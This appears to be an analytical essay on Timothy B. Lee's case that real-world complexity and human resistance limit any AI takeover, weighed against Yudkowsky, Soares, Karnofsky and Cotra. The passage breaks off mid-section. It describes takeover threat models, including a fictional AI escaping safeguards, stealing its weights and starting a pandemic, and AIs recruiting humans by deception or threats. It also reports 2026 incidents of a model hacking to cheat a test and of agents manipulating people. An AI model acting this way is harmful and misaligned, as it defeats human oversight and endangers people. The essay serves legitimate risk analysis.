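# Timothy B. Lee's argument that real-world complexity limits any AI takeover

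## The takeover argument and the step Lee rejects

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, accepts that AI may eventually surpass human intelligence but denies that it could then take over the world. In his view, power depends on experiments, practical know-how, material resources and the cooperation of other people, none of which intelligence alone supplies.

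Lee gave the latest full version of this view in September 2025, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2010s, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit of which Soares is president. In the review, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee divides their argument into three steps:

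1. People are on course to build AI systems with superhuman intelligence.
2. Those systems will gain a great deal of power over the physical world.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that the systems use that power for good.

The book's conclusion depends on all three steps, so a critic can block the argument by rejecting any one of them. Lee rejects the second. According to him, sceptics outside the AI industry usually reject the first because they think superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. Many people inside the industry accept the first two steps and disagree about the third.

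Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with future systems of this kind, not with those available when they wrote. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes them describing both a machine that would exceed "every human at almost every mental task" and one "smarter than humanity collectively". The second standard is far higher, since humanity collectively includes its governments, armies and laboratories, and an AI that met only the first would find it much harder to take over.

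Yudkowsky and Soares have several reasons for expecting such a machine. Companies are openly trying to build it and stand to profit. AI may come to automate AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. No law of physics holds machine minds at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, adds that once computers can do a task, they tend to do it far better than people soon afterwards. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Writers on AI risk use "fast takeoff" to mean a similar jump in general ability, from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within days, weeks or months.

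The third step concerns alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Engineers build a modern AI model by running a fairly simple optimisation procedure over an enormous body of text to set billions of numbers in a mathematical structure, rather than by writing the model line by line. Nobody can read from those numbers how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They argue that training rewards success, and that a system good at succeeding will act as though it wants things, just as a chess program acts as though it wants to win. Its goals may end up far from those its makers intended, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. The outcome they fear is a rogue AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and resists correction.

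### The authors' case for the second step

A rogue AI threatens everyone only if it can defeat humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that it could. They compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment's officers could not have named the weapons that would beat them, because nobody had yet worked out the science. A superintelligence might likewise use science that people have not yet discovered. In Kraus's summary, they also argue that an AI would have some hardware advantages. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also hold more in memory, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human errors of reasoning.

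They are most concrete about biology. They write that building custom organisms depends less on producing the tools than on understanding the "design language" of DNA and RNA. If so, what humans lack is understanding, which a superintelligence would have in abundance. Their "best wild guess", which Understanding AI quotes, is that it would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design genomes for its own life forms. They cite trees, "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", as proof that such factories are physically possible. A tree grows and reproduces using common materials, with no help from human industry. They conclude that anything that understood biochemistry at the deepest level could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes.

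The example matters so much to a dispute about power because an AI with such factories would no longer need people to mine, manufacture or repair things for it. The tree is good evidence that machinery of this sort can exist, but not of how long a designer would need, and the authors themselves call the week a guess. Laboratory work might slow everything down, but Kraus reports that they expect a superintelligence to limit the delay by relying on simulation, getting more out of existing data, designing with wide margins for error and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus allows that these methods could bring very large speed-ups, but doubts that they would make microscopic factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

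Three chapters of the book follow a rogue AI named Sable. It gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs that copy unwatched. It then gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. After that, it improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

The story illustrates the danger, but the second step does not depend on it. A reader made the underlying point to Lee in the comments on Understanding AI, arguing that a weak chess player has no idea how Magnus Carlsen would beat him but would still lose. On this reasoning, a critic gains little by finding flaws in one imagined plan and instead needs a general reason why greater intelligence would not lead to control. Lee tries to give one.

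### What Lee grants and what he denies

Lee concedes much of the argument. In Understanding AI, he calls people who think superintelligence is too distant to matter "too complacent". He gives no date, but he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should start taking these questions seriously. He also says the authors are right that people will be unable to design AI models that predictably follow instructions or put human values first.

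That second concession makes Lee's case depend almost entirely on the second step. Kraus, like Lee, holds that intelligence is not the same as power, but Kraus also treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question, so a reader who is unconvinced by the point about power still has another reason for hope. Lee has given up that reason. The concession also affects his remedies, because he expects people to defend themselves with AI systems that they can still steer. If nobody can assure alignment, that defence has to rely on steering that is only good enough.

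Lee calls the second step the weakest link, but he states it in two ways. In his list, superhuman systems gain "a lot of power over the physical world". A few paragraphs later, such a system becomes so powerful that it could kill everyone. His objections are to the stronger version. He has no doubt that AI will give people new capabilities, and he allows that it may help to win battles or influence elections. He does not believe that it could master such things, because experiments are slow and large social systems are hard to predict. Nor does he believe that a rogue AI could overcome opponents who start with nearly all the resources and have AI of their own. He writes that it is hard to be sure because no superintelligent system exists yet, and he concludes only that the book's pessimistic case did not convince him.

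Lee thinks an AI could not take control of the world from people by cleverness, but he does not rule out that people will hand it over. In 2023 he told a reader of his first essay on the subject, in the comments on Understanding AI, that it was "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, though he admitted that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do it.

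### Lee's writings from 2023 to 2026

Lee describes himself in *About Timothy B. Lee* as a reporter with a master's degree in computer science from Princeton. He wrote for the Washington Post, Vox.com and Ars Technica before he started Understanding AI in 2023.

In his first essay on takeover, from about May 2023, Lee argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start out with none of them. In *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?*, a podcast from 10 May, Wright and Lee (2023) discussed why Lee was a "singularity skeptic" and how exactly an AI would take over.

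The second essay, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, followed in November 2023. In it Lee argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had impressed Elon Musk and Sam Altman before they helped to found OpenAI. Lee distinguished a weak superintelligence thesis, that AI systems will eventually outdo people at most or all cognitive tasks, from a strong one, that a single system will become expert in many fields fast enough to seize control of the world. He thought it "entirely possible" that AI would surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but he rejected the strong thesis and Bostrom's prediction of a singleton, a single agent or body with no rival able to check it. He argued that a lack of knowledge limits intelligence more than a lack of computing power does, and that much valuable knowledge is scattered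 among millions of people and organisations. In a reply to a reader, he added that some of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words.

Lee's position changed somewhat between this essay and the 2025 review. In 2023 he suspected that on many tasks AI would level off around human performance once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, and he predicted that no single AI would be better than humans at everything. By 2025 he was asking how soon AI would surpass human intelligence, and he expected the first superhuman model to be only slightly ahead of the smartest people. He still argued against a takeover, but relied less on the idea that AI might stay weak.

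In August 2024, Lee addressed recursive self-improvement in his Understanding AI essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. Bostrom had imagined an AI that designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, with superintelligence arriving perhaps in minutes, hours or days. Lee replied that AI was already helping to build AI, and that no sudden jump had followed. He counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on its language model Llama 3.1 where the company described using Llama-based models to filter or generate training data. The human workforce had still grown, from about 170 people credited for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. A reader objected in the comments that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only once AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks. The Llama figures don't rule that out, since they describe a stage at which people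 still did much of the work.

The same essay also considered slower scenarios, from Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, in which people create billions of AI systems that gradually become richer and more powerful than their makers. These scenarios need neither a fast takeoff nor a singleton, so Lee's arguments against Bostrom do not apply to them. Lee answered that an AI can be useful without broad ambitions of its own. For example, the software that drives Waymo's taxis will cross a double yellow line to get around a parked car, but it does not choose its customers or set its fares.

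*Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in Understanding AI in October 2024, is a sympathetic account of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Lee saw some of their arguments as close to his own. He also repeated his advice from 2023 to keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet and to keep human operators in control of drones. He counted automated weapons that go rogue or are hacked among the most plausible existential risks from AI. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares came eleven months later.

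Lee took up a related question in the spring of 2026. OpenAI was aiming to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and some people expected this to set off rapid recursive self-improvement. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, Lee replied that this might happen eventually but would take a while. He argued that language models pick up hunches and unspoken patterns during training, but their weights stay fixed afterwards. An AI agent gets through a long project by writing notes for its successors, so anything it cannot put into words is lost at each handover. He suspected that people would have to do the deep thinking "for at least the next few years". By August, his colleague Kai Williams was reporting in Understanding AI on mathematicians grappling with the possibility that AI would surpass them. That fits poorly with Lee's forecast, although mathematics needs no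 laboratory.

The spring essay bears on how soon the first step might come true, but it does not discuss takeover, and nothing in it suggests that Lee has changed his mind. In July 2026 he covered an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to help it cheat on a test. His subtitle urged organisations to patch their vulnerabilities quickly, consistent with his 2023 advice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) places that summer's hacking in a longer sequence that began in May, when AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI. The newsletter's list of posts from June to early August 2026 includes no new essay by Lee on takeover, and his September 2025 review appears to be his latest full statement on the subject.

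## Can intelligence replace experiments and experience?

Lee's first reason for rejecting the second step is that cleverness cannot take the place of trying things out. He does not set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Living organisms, battles and societies are too complex for anyone to predict in detail.
2. Anyone who wants to control them must therefore test predictions in the real world.
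3. Tests take time and materials, and they often go wrong.
4. So, beyond some point, extra intelligence brings little extra control.

In his 2025 review in Understanding AI, Lee applies this to elections and cultural change as well as to biology and war. He accepts that smarter people think of better experiments. But the results regularly surprise even the smartest people, so he thinks progress often has to wait for real-world experience, however much brainpower is available.

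Others made similar arguments before Lee. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who both held that a complex environment limits prediction and therefore intelligence. Lawrence argued that uncertainty in forecasting builds up so quickly that beyond a certain date further computation is of no use. The blogger billjackson7 gives a more exact version of the argument in *Interface bound agents #3*, though not with Lee in mind. A device that samples sound a given number of times per second can capture only frequencies up to half that number. Speech lies at roughly 300 to 3,400 cycles per second, so a machine that takes 100 samples per second cannot make out the words, however intelligent it is. At 8,000 samples per second, speech is intelligible. The example shows that such limits exist, but also that an AI with good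 enough sensors may never reach them.

### Grown and crafted systems

Lee accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's point that engineers grow AI models rather than craft them, but uses it to argue against them. They compare training to evolution, which gave peacocks large tails because early peahens came to prefer them, even though the tails make the birds easier for predators to catch. They argue that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee replies that living things are grown too. If engineers cannot predict what a trained network will do, however clever they are, he doubts that a superintelligence could predict what a newly designed genome will do.

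The tension is real, but aligning an AI is harder than planning an attack. Engineers need an aligned AI to behave well in every situation it meets, including those they never tested. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and can choose one whose outcome is fairly easy to predict. A reader commenting on the review at Understanding AI similarly wrote that an AI whose predictions were far from perfect could still wipe out humanity if it was a lot better than people.

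Another reader quoted the essayist Gwern on fusion reactors. The plasma in a reactor is chaotic, but fast control systems hold it together by correcting it as it moves, so speed makes up for poor prediction. This works because the reactor's operators can measure the plasma and act on it at every moment. A rogue AI would not start out with anything like that access to an electorate or an enemy army.

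Lee's comparison also raises a problem for his own argument. Engineers built ChatGPT without understanding how it thinks, so it is possible to make powerful things without being able to predict them. An AI might do the same in biology by producing many variants and keeping those that work, without understanding the results. But this method takes a great many trials, and their speed depends on what is being grown. A computer can make each small correction to a neural network very quickly, while bacteria need many minutes to divide and trees need years to mature.

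### What chess leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares often return to chess, where machines have outplayed the best humans for decades. Lee considers chess a poor model of the world because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. A general does not know everything the enemy has or intends, and a battle almost always develops in ways the planners did not expect.

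A reader of Lee's 2023 essay objected in the comments on Understanding AI that chess is less simple than this suggests. With about 35 options at an average move, no program can search the whole game, so programs judge positions by rules of thumb, as people do. The reader added that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, beats almost all humans even though it cannot see everything its opponent is doing. Hidden information and a huge number of possible moves are therefore not enough to stop an AI from beating people. But AlphaStar trained by competing against other versions of itself, and AlphaZero, a related program, learned chess by playing itself for nine hours. Because rules define a game completely, every practice game was an easy-to-run and perfectly accurate experiment, but nobody has a similar copy of a war or an economy to practise on.

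*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* does not address Lee, but it raises a different difficulty by arguing that an AI might win a fight for control of the future without being better than humans at everything. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, more than 800 points above the human record, which in theory gives it odds of 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. It wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human.

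One reader of the 2025 review used chess to support Lee instead. The top programs mostly draw with one another, and the reader suspected that even a perfect player would mostly draw against them, which would mean that extra intelligence soon stops helping. But those programs already play far better than any human. The limits of prediction would protect people from an AI takeover only if they were close to what people can already do, and Lee gives no measure of how close they are.

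### Edison, Waymo and unwritten knowledge

Lee uses the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament. Lee's October 2024 essay in Understanding AI repeats the example and quotes Edison's remark that "everything comes from the outside". Edison's search was long partly because he had little theory to guide him. With modern tables of melting points, an inventor could rule out many candidates without testing them and test the rest side by side, but those tables exist only because other people ran the tests first.

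The same essay takes a more recent example from Narayanan and Kapoor. By the late 2010s many companies had prototype self-driving cars, but Waymo needed more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, in Phoenix. In 2024 its cars still sometimes needed help from remote operators. The obstacle was "edge cases", rare situations that engineers discover only by driving on public roads. Extra computing power does not reveal them, and data from other fields helps little. As Lee puts it, an AI designing rockets needs data about rockets, not French literature.

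Waymo is good evidence that experience matters, but weaker evidence of how long a rogue AI would need to acquire it. The company had to avoid killing anyone while its cars learned. A reader of the 2025 review pointed out that experiments can go much faster if the experimenter cares only about speed. Software can also pass a lesson from one car to the whole fleet, whereas each human driver must learn it separately.

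Some knowledge is harder to collect because nobody has written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most human knowledge "is tacit and cannot be codified", and expect AI to need long periods of learning from people. Lee told a reader in 2023 that an AI could persuade people to help it gather such knowledge, but not much faster than a human could.

This is a serious obstacle for an AI working from outside. It matters less for one that many companies already use, since that AI would see how people do their jobs and what results they get. Lee himself said in 2026 that language models pick up unspoken patterns during training, so they could in principle learn tacit knowledge if somebody records the right data.

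### Can simulation replace tests?

The longest argument about testing took place in the Understanding AI comments under the 2023 essay. Lee wrote that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader answered that physical testing is only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything.

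Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a launch down to the atomic level. Every simulation relies on simplifications, and the only way to check them is to compare the simulation with a physical test. Even a good simulation can differ from the actual rocket, for example because a supplier gave inaccurate specifications for a part. In his view, more computing power can reduce the number of physical tests but never eliminate them.

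The reader then argued that past data can do much of this checking. Engineers get even a completely new skyscraper design right the first time, without building a series of them and watching them fall down. A superintelligence could also run tests, many of them at once. It needs only to keep their number low enough, and run them quickly enough, to outmanoeuvre people.

Each of them chose an example that suits his case. Builders know from long experience how steel and concrete behave, and they can allow generous safety margins. Rocket engineers have to keep weight down, so they have less room for error. A new kind of organism or weapon is probably more like the rocket, because there is less data about it. Lee is probably right that some tests will always be necessary, but that alone does not rule out a takeover, since an AI could run a few and still succeed.

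Yudkowsky has made far stronger claims about how much a superintelligence could learn from little data. In Understanding AI, a reader of the 2025 review quoted his 2008 claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. Yudkowsky meant only that it would be considering the theory as one hypothesis. It would need more evidence to learn which of its hypotheses was true, and Lee says that intelligence cannot replace gathering that evidence.

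An AI that relies on simulation also has to notice when the simulation is wrong. In 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described SciResearch-Eval, a test of this skill from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An AI agent designs its own experiments to measure how a material conducts heat and interprets them with a simulator that may be "under-resolved or physically wrong". It must also state how uncertain it is about each result.

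### How much faster could a project go?

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that are not Lee's, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a project takes a human team one year of thinking and one year of physical work, and an AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster.

| Change | Thinking | Physical work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 365 days | 365 days | 730 days | 1 |
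| Thinking is 1,000 times faster | 0.4 days | 365 days | 365.4 days | about 2 |
| Better choices also cut physical work to a fifth | 0.4 days | 73 days | 73.4 days | about 10 |
| The remaining tests also run ten at a time | 0.4 days | 7.3 days | 7.7 days | about 95 |

If physical work takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and shrinks to a fraction *r* of its former length, while thinking becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*s* + *p* × *r*). Once *s* is large, the speed-up is close to 1 / (*p* × *r*), and increasing *s* further barely changes it. Lee is therefore right that faster thinking alone soon stops helping, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that better thinking makes *r* smaller.

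The answer depends on how many tests intelligence can save and how many of the rest can run in parallel, which varies from field to field. A laboratory with enough equipment can screen thousands of chemicals at once, but extra equipment does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A reader of the 2025 review argued that experiments at the scale of nanotechnology would be quick and easy to run in parallel, unlike those that need a giant particle collider. Neither Lee nor his readers estimate *r* for any technology that a takeover would require.

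### Measuring takeoff by physical technology

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, suggests a way to compare people's expectations on this point. She measures the speed of takeoff by progress in physical technology, because "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" are vague terms. Her baseline is the average pace of the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

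She describes three answers:

- **Fast takeoff:** AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months. It then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff:** the feedback loop also needs robots and factories to make chips and other hardware. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.
- **No takeoff:** research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down.

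Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold the third view. She does not discuss Lee, and he has not given a figure on her scale. He rejects the fast view, since he criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for expecting a transformation over months rather than decades. His argument about experiments is compatible with both of the others. If AI made every project ten times faster, as in the third row of the table, a decade's progress would take a year, even though each project still depended on physical tests.

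The difference matters because a lead in AI could become a lead in weapons. Cotra writes that a developer six months ahead could probably impose its will on everyone else if those months brought centuries of progress in weapons technology. Six months would bring one year of progress at twice the old pace, and five years at ten times the old pace. In a footnote to the version of the essay crossposted from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she adds that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for AI that can fully automate science.

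Cotra thinks that a year or two after superhuman AI agents begin developing technology, they will likely have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. JS Denain and Anson Ho question the basis for this forecast in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. They are less sure that enough skilled AI workers could then build these technologies in a couple of years, because almost nobody has worked out how hard the technologies are to build.

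They propose that researchers choose a specific technology, state how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate the time or resources needed. They don't supply such an estimate and know of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. That is far faster than human industry grows, but the calculation assumes the robots already exist.

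Denain and Ho also argue that theory can run well ahead of experiment. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. The case supports both sides, since he identified the right fuels on paper, but engineers took another 41 years to get a rocket into space. Denain and Ho admit that they chose their examples from among successes.

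### Mathematics, software and medicine

AI's results in 2026 show that what it can achieve in a field depends heavily on the kind of test the field requires. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists several results from mathematics. AI constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. It proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in the proof-checking language Lean. It also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean. This work needed no laboratory because a proof can be checked by reasoning alone.

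These results count against one of Lee's broader statements. In 2023 he told a reader that in most domains, data generated by AI cannot create genuinely new knowledge, because "only interactions with the external world can do that". Mathematics is a large exception. The results do not affect his narrower claim about organisms, battles and societies.

Software falls between mathematics and biology because it needs testing, but the tests run on computers. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. Lee points out that experiments are slow, but that would offer little protection against a rogue AI that attacked through computer networks. Genewein and colleagues are cautious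 about the physical world, writing that progress far beyond the human level would not mean that AI is omnipotent, or certain to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots.

Their list of results includes only one from medicine, a system in which AI agents propose competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Past data helps a good deal here because doctors already know much about how such drugs affect people. But to learn whether a drug works against a second disease, researchers still have to give it to patients and wait for the results.

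## Could an AI overcome governments, companies and rival AIs?

Lee's second reason for doubting a takeover is that people would resist it. Two chess players begin with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can settle the game. But Lee points out in his 2025 review in Understanding AI that a struggle for control of the world would start very unequally. Governments, large companies and other institutions already hold the money, land, factories and weapons, and they "won't want to give up their power". A rogue AI would have to take these things from people who could also ask other AIs for advice.

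### Wartime scientists and their leaders

Lee's main historical example comes from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the first nuclear weapons, while Alan Turing and other mathematicians at Bletchley Park worked out how to read encrypted Nazi messages. They helped win the war, but none gained much political power. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman stayed in charge, although Lee thinks they were less intelligent than Fermi or Turing. The scientists' ideas were useless without enriched uranium and intercepted messages, which took a government's resources to obtain.

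The example shows that leaders can use people cleverer than themselves without losing control of them. It is weaker evidence about a rogue AI, because Fermi and Turing weren't trying to seize power and could not copy themselves. Their advantage also lay in physics and mathematics, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a machine that would beat Roosevelt at politics too. And if brilliant work mainly strengthens whoever is already in charge, AI may still be dangerous because of what those people do with it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

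The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares, compares people facing a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting against their parents. Small children don't know what will give them away. They deny using the superglue while it is all over their hands, and they don't realise that their parents can text each other. The reviewer expects that human plans for containing a far better planner will fail in the same way. But parents also own the house, hold the money and are much stronger than their children, so the comparison doesn't make the distinction Lee cares about, between intelligence and resources.

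### Knowledge spread across a society

Humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years before they had much power over nature. They gained most of that power in the last few thousand years because societies accumulated tools and knowledge, not because individuals became smarter. A commenter on Lee's first 2023 essay in Understanding AI applied this point to the European conquest of the Americas. The Europeans were no smarter than the people they met, but they brought diseases and modern weapons. Without their tools, they would have needed decades to make a gun.

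In his November 2023 essay in Understanding AI, Lee drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered across the economy. Lee thinks people who expect one AI to master everything make a similar mistake. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so they or their partners will probably have the best AI for designing them. Armies and defence contractors know how to make weapons and are unlikely to teach a rogue AI. So he expected many AIs with different strengths, in a competitive economy "not too different from the one we have now".

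Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers a similar claim by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that ability has turned out to be fairly general. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Researchers have found a similar general factor in humans, rats and other animals. He also sees no compelling reason to expect AI progress to stop just below the human level.

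This counts against Lee's prediction of many specialised AIs, none of them better than people at everything, but not against his point about weapons makers, because even a very general model cannot learn from files it has never seen. A rogue AI would have to steal those files or find an employee willing to hand them over.

### Millions of ordinary workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. The post is not a reply to Lee. Karnofsky starts from the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. If development takes *C* units of computing and one copy uses *c* units a year, the developer can run *C*/*c* copies for a year on the same hardware.

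Using figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that if human-level AI arrives around 2036, there would be several hundred million copies of it. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it. To avoid being switched off, they would need property of their own, which human allies could buy or rent for them. The AIs might recruit these allies with promises, deception or threats.

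Lee answered this essay in the comments on his first 2023 piece in Understanding AI. He considered an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and wants to build an army. In most rich countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the workers would realise what they were making and tell the government. On a deserted island the AI would have no neighbours, but it would first have to build ports and airports, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concluded that any such group would "get noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat", though he admitted that a superintelligence might think of something he could not.

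Karnofsky's workforce is a few hundred times larger than the one Lee imagined, but extra digital workers would do little to help an AI hide a factory. Human allies would help more, because officials would meet a real chief executive who runs a real company, but hiding an army is still much harder than hiding who owns a business.

In his main scenario, however, Karnofsky expects people to put AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps with control of robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave well until they see a chance to take over together, so they don't need a secret army. Lee's objections about permits and islands don't apply here, and he has agreed that people would be in trouble if they put a hostile AI in charge of everything.

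The argument depends on the AIs cooperating, which Karnofsky assumes at the outset. If the copies do not share an aim, they are just a very large workforce. One of Lee's readers doubted that an AI could be aligned even with itself. If nobody knows how to give a model the goals they want, a rogue AI may also be unable to give its own goals to the improved versions of itself that it trains.

### Can an AI win people over?

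An AI that cannot yet do physical work needs people to do it. In the Understanding AI comments under the November 2023 essay, someone who appears to be Lee rejects the idea that superintelligence would bring a "persuasiveness superpower". He argues that people are most open to those they trust and feel connected to, and that meeting in person works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anyone. Lee also expected that if a stranger started asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would tell them to stop talking. A reader replied that large organisations still fall for phishing, in which fraudsters pose as someone the victim trusts.

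Chatbots have since gained some of the trust that Lee says they lack. According to The Argument, suicidal young people have confided in them, and some users have believed chatbots that told them they had made a breakthrough in physics. AI agents have organised events and persuaded people to give them a lot of money. Yudkowsky and colleagues also mention an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's AI agents manipulated people.

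These cases show that AI can influence some people, but not how often it succeeds or how long the effect lasts. Readers of Lee's 2025 review in Understanding AI disagreed about one case, in which people bid up a cryptocurrency associated with a chatbot's Twitter account and the investor Marc Andreessen sent the account $50,000 in Bitcoin. One reader dismissed this as a joke that proved "less than nothing", while another called it a proof of concept. Paying an amusing chatbot is certainly easier than betraying one's country for it, but an AI would not have to reveal its purpose and could give each helper a task that looked harmless.

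An AI could also pay for help. One commenter on Lee's first essay noted that people already earn money in remote jobs and could use that money to hire others in cities they never visit. Employers don't need to befriend workers or meet them in person to hire them for routine work.

### The second-best AI

Lee thinks people playing against a chess program would have "about a 50/50 chance" if they ran their own copy and played the moves it recommended. In the 2025 review in Understanding AI, he applies the same idea to an AI takeover, which he argues depends on whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He expects rival companies to catch up with the first superhuman model within a few months.

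How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that AI ability can be measured on a scale and doubles every *d* months. A lead of *L* months then makes the best system 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, the best system is about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Lee's test is therefore reassuring only if there is no fast takeoff. A reader of the review objected in Understanding AI that with recursive self-improvement there might be no second superintelligence.

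Another reader replied that the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were "all quite comparable" in 2025, so none of the companies seemed likely to leave the others far behind. But that compares released models, and the companies may have stronger ones in-house. Alexander writes that the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was an internal one "just beyond GPT-6". If an unreleased model went rogue, most governments and companies would have to defend themselves with weaker ones. Its developer could use an equally strong model, but that might just be another copy of the rogue model.

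Speed also matters. A reader noted that a human who consults a chess program is more likely to lose in a timed game. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that neither a person nor the US government could control someone who ran a thousand times faster. Even a loyal employee at that speed would experience a wait of hours or days for each answer from the boss. The person in Aguirre's example is also physically faster, which a thinking program would not be, but thinking speed could still matter a great deal in a conflict over computer networks. The defenders might then have to let their own AI act without asking them first, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's advice to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

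Even an equally capable defender might fail where destroying is easier than defending. If a defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attack, independently of the others, its chance of stopping 100 in a row is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). Stopping most attacks may not be enough when a single one, such as a pandemic, could kill most people. But an AI that still relied on people to run power stations would endanger its own electricity supply with such an attack, so it would have a reason to wait until machines could do that work.

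### Could people trust the AIs that defend them?

Lee's remedy is in tension with his concession that nobody can ensure alignment. He answers that developers can already change a model's behavior by prompting it (giving it written instructions) or fine-tuning it (training it further). He thinks it "pretty likely", though not guaranteed, that people will still be able to make copies of the leading models with different goals, so that if one copy goes rogue, others should be willing to help.

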